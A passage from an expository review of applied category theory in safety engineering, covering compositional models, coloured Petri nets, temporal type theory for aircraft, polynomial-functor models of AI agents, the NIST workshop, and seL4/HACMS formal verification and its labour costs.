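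Composing models can break this guarantee. Suppose a second model shares the variable *s* and adds 0.1*s* to its rate of change. The sum *s*² + *c*² then grows at a rate of 0.2*s*², and the oscillation eventually exceeds any limit. The combined model is a correct gluing of its parts, but the certificate holds only if nothing else changes *s*. Fiadeiro and Maibaum's locality axiom expresses this kind of assumption. CatColab's new features build, display and simulate models, so users have to establish safety properties by other means.

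AlgebraicJulia is an older collection of packages for scientific computing with categories. Its developers have used it to model epidemics and run physical simulations. Patterson, Lynch and colleagues (2026) released a new version of its core package, *AlgebraicJulia/Catlab.jl*, in March. CatColab can now call this package, but only for a proof of concept that converts a diagram into tables. More advanced simulations are planned.

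StockFlow, an AlgebraicJulia project, has come close to practical use. Wolchover (2026) recounts in *Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place?* that the computer scientist Nathaniel Osgood worked on Canada's pandemic response and was frustrated that existing software did not let experts from different fields combine their knowledge. He and Baez helped develop StockFlow, which lets one specialist model how a disease spreads and another model differences in health between groups, and can then join the two models. Osgood teaches it to his students, but other epidemiologists have not yet adopted it.

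### Coloured Petri nets

In a *coloured* Petri net, each token carries data, whereas the tokens in an ordinary net are identical. This makes coloured nets a candidate for world models. Suppose a token represents a box of vaccine and carries the box's temperature. The box leaves a warehouse at 4 °C, warms by 0.5 °C an hour on the truck, and must not exceed 8 °C, so it has to arrive within 8 hours. If the delivery time is exponentially distributed with a mean of 2 hours, the probability of arriving too late is *e*⁻⁴, or about 2%.

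This small model combines a discrete move, continuous warming and chance. An engineer could study each with a separate tool, but the 2% depends on all three. Participants in ARIA's 2024 meeting raised the question of extending such nets to systems with infinitely many dimensions, such as the temperature at every point in the box. According to Baez, Jade Master was to develop coloured Petri nets as one of the programme's example applications.

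### Aircraft, robots and agents

Patrick Schultz and David Spivak developed *temporal type theory*, a logic for behaviour over intervals of time, and applied it to keeping aircraft at a safe distance. It is closely related to the contracts in Speranzon and colleagues' collision avoidance example. A simplified case with a single aircraft illustrates the kind of proof it supports. Suppose that:

- A warning system commands "climb" whenever the aircraft is below 600 metres, and "level flight" otherwise.
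- The pilot carries out each command exactly 5 seconds later.
- The aircraft climbs at 10 metres per second on "climb" and keeps its altitude on "level flight".

If the aircraft starts in level flight near the ground, it begins to climb after 5 seconds and reaches a safe altitude of 600 metres at most 60 seconds later. Because it never descends, it is at a safe altitude from 65 seconds onward. The proof combines a program's decisions, a human delay and continuous motion in one logic. It assumes that the pilot obeys the warning, and it does not account for random behaviour. In 2024, ARIA's researchers still listed extending temporal type theory to random behaviour as a question to explore.

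Esther Aguado and colleagues used category theory to model the robots from Marathon 2, an earlier experiment in which the robots travelled a marathon's distance among students on a university campus. The model includes the robots' recovery mechanisms, and Aguado and colleagues propose that a robot could consult such a model while operating. The distance travelled is evidence for the robots' navigation software, which others had built and tested without the categorical model.

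Bakirtzis's AlgebraicSystems proposal also concerns existing models. Engineers often keep separate models of the same autonomous system for different purposes, such as safety and security. Bakirtzis wants to connect these models through translations that preserve their structure, so that the tools for one can work with the others. His earlier aircraft contracts illustrate the approach, but they do not prove how the aircraft itself behaves.

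*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) models AI agents with *polynomial functors*, which describe interfaces whose possible inputs depend on the current output. For example, an agent that calls a calculator can receive only a number, while an agent that asks its user a question can receive any text. The paper claims to be the first to use polynomial functors to model the interfaces of language-model agents and verify safety properties of how the agents are connected. Each of its certificates contains a theorem, a map from the theorem's symbols to features of the architecture, and a derivation that a computer can replay. A theorem might state that no message leaves the system until every reviewing agent has approved it. This would hold even if the reviewers approved everything, so it could not show that the messages are harmless.

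### The NIST workshop

In November 2022, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) brought together about 50 people from industry, government and universities to discuss category theory in engineering. Its first workshop on applied category theory, in 2017, had about 20 participants. *Workshop on Compositional Structures in Systems Engineering and Design* (Breiner, Moeller and colleagues, 2024) summarises the talks from the 2022 meeting.

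Ryan Wisnesky of the company Conexus presented one of the most practical applications, a method that merges spreadsheets from different engineers into one database and keeps each original as a view of it. Suppose one engineer's spreadsheet lists the pumps in a building, and another's sets a 5-kilowatt limit on their total power. If the first engineer chooses a pump that would exceed the limit, the database can flag the change, even though the limit appears only in the second spreadsheet. The method catches conflicts with written rules but does not check how the pumps behave.

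Other talks were further from practical use. Alan Hylton of NASA described mathematics for a future solar-system internet whose connections would change as planets and spacecraft move. Angeline Aguinaldo described how a robot could update its plan when the objects around it change, but left plans that combine several objects and actions for future work.

The participants wanted a list of problems common to several industries, shared funding, and a standard language for exchanging models between tools. Breiner and colleagues add that a lack of coordination and education was holding the field back.

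### Verification without category theory

The best evidence that formal proofs can protect real vehicles comes from work that did not use category theory. seL4 is a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that controls how programs use memory and communicate. In 2009, its developers completed a machine-checked proof that its C code meets its specification. The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of other code worked correctly.

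From 2012, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) used seL4 and other verified software in its HACMS programme, first on a quadcopter and then on a Boeing helicopter. Professional attackers tried to take control of the aircraft. In one helicopter test, they started with access to the part of the computer that handled the camera but could not reach the flight-control software from there. Ammann cites these results as evidence that verified components can withstand sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

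This is Rushby's partitioning in practice. The engineers did not need a true contract for the camera software, because the kernel limited what that software could affect. They also used assume-guarantee contracts to reason about how the components fitted together, without expressing them in category theory. The attackers tested security against intrusion but did not test whether the helicopter could safely accept a new component in flight.

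The main obstacle is the amount of labor that proofs require. The original seL4 kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and its proof took roughly 20 person-years, or one person-year for every 435 lines. At that rate, verifying a program of 10 million lines would take about 23,000 person-years, even if larger programs were no harder per line. ARIA hopes that AI can reduce this work, and Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall for power grids and other infrastructure as a first demonstration. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

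### Does category theory help?

Several of the results support the sceptical view that category theory mostly restates methods engineers already have. Capucci and Myers's rules for Moore machines and for stable systems had predecessors that did not use categories, Specware needed no deep category theory, and HACMS, the most demanding practical test, used no category theory at all.

But restating a method can also show how to extend it. By looking for a functor, Watanabe and colleagues discovered what they had to record about each part, and Capucci and Myers obtained rules that cover several kinds of machine. These results help people who develop verification methods, though an engineer who needs to verify one controller may never notice them.

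The field's supporters put more emphasis on combining kinds of models that other methods keep separate. Wolchover describes Spivak's vision of a company that formally connects all its databases and spreadsheets, and StockFlow has the same goal in epidemiology. Baez (2025) suggests in *Safeguarded AI Meeting* that ARIA chose category theory because software based on general abstract mathematics is more flexible and easier to verify.

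Engineers already connect different kinds of models by running several simulators together and passing numbers between them. Wolchover reports that applied category theorists have made no headway in climate science, partly because climate models work well enough despite being patched together without rigour. But passing numbers between simulators does not prove anything about the combined system, so the categorical approach has a clearer advantage where someone needs a guarantee. Temporal type theory and coloured Petri nets can express such guarantees, but the examples so far are small.

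Amar Hadzihasanovic, one of the programme's researchers, told Wolchover that when modellers hear about the benefits of starting from first principles, they ask how long it will take. They have to do a lot of work before they gain anything. The small card-key trial of Specware at least measured a benefit to weigh against that work, but it compared Specware with conventional development, not with another formal method.
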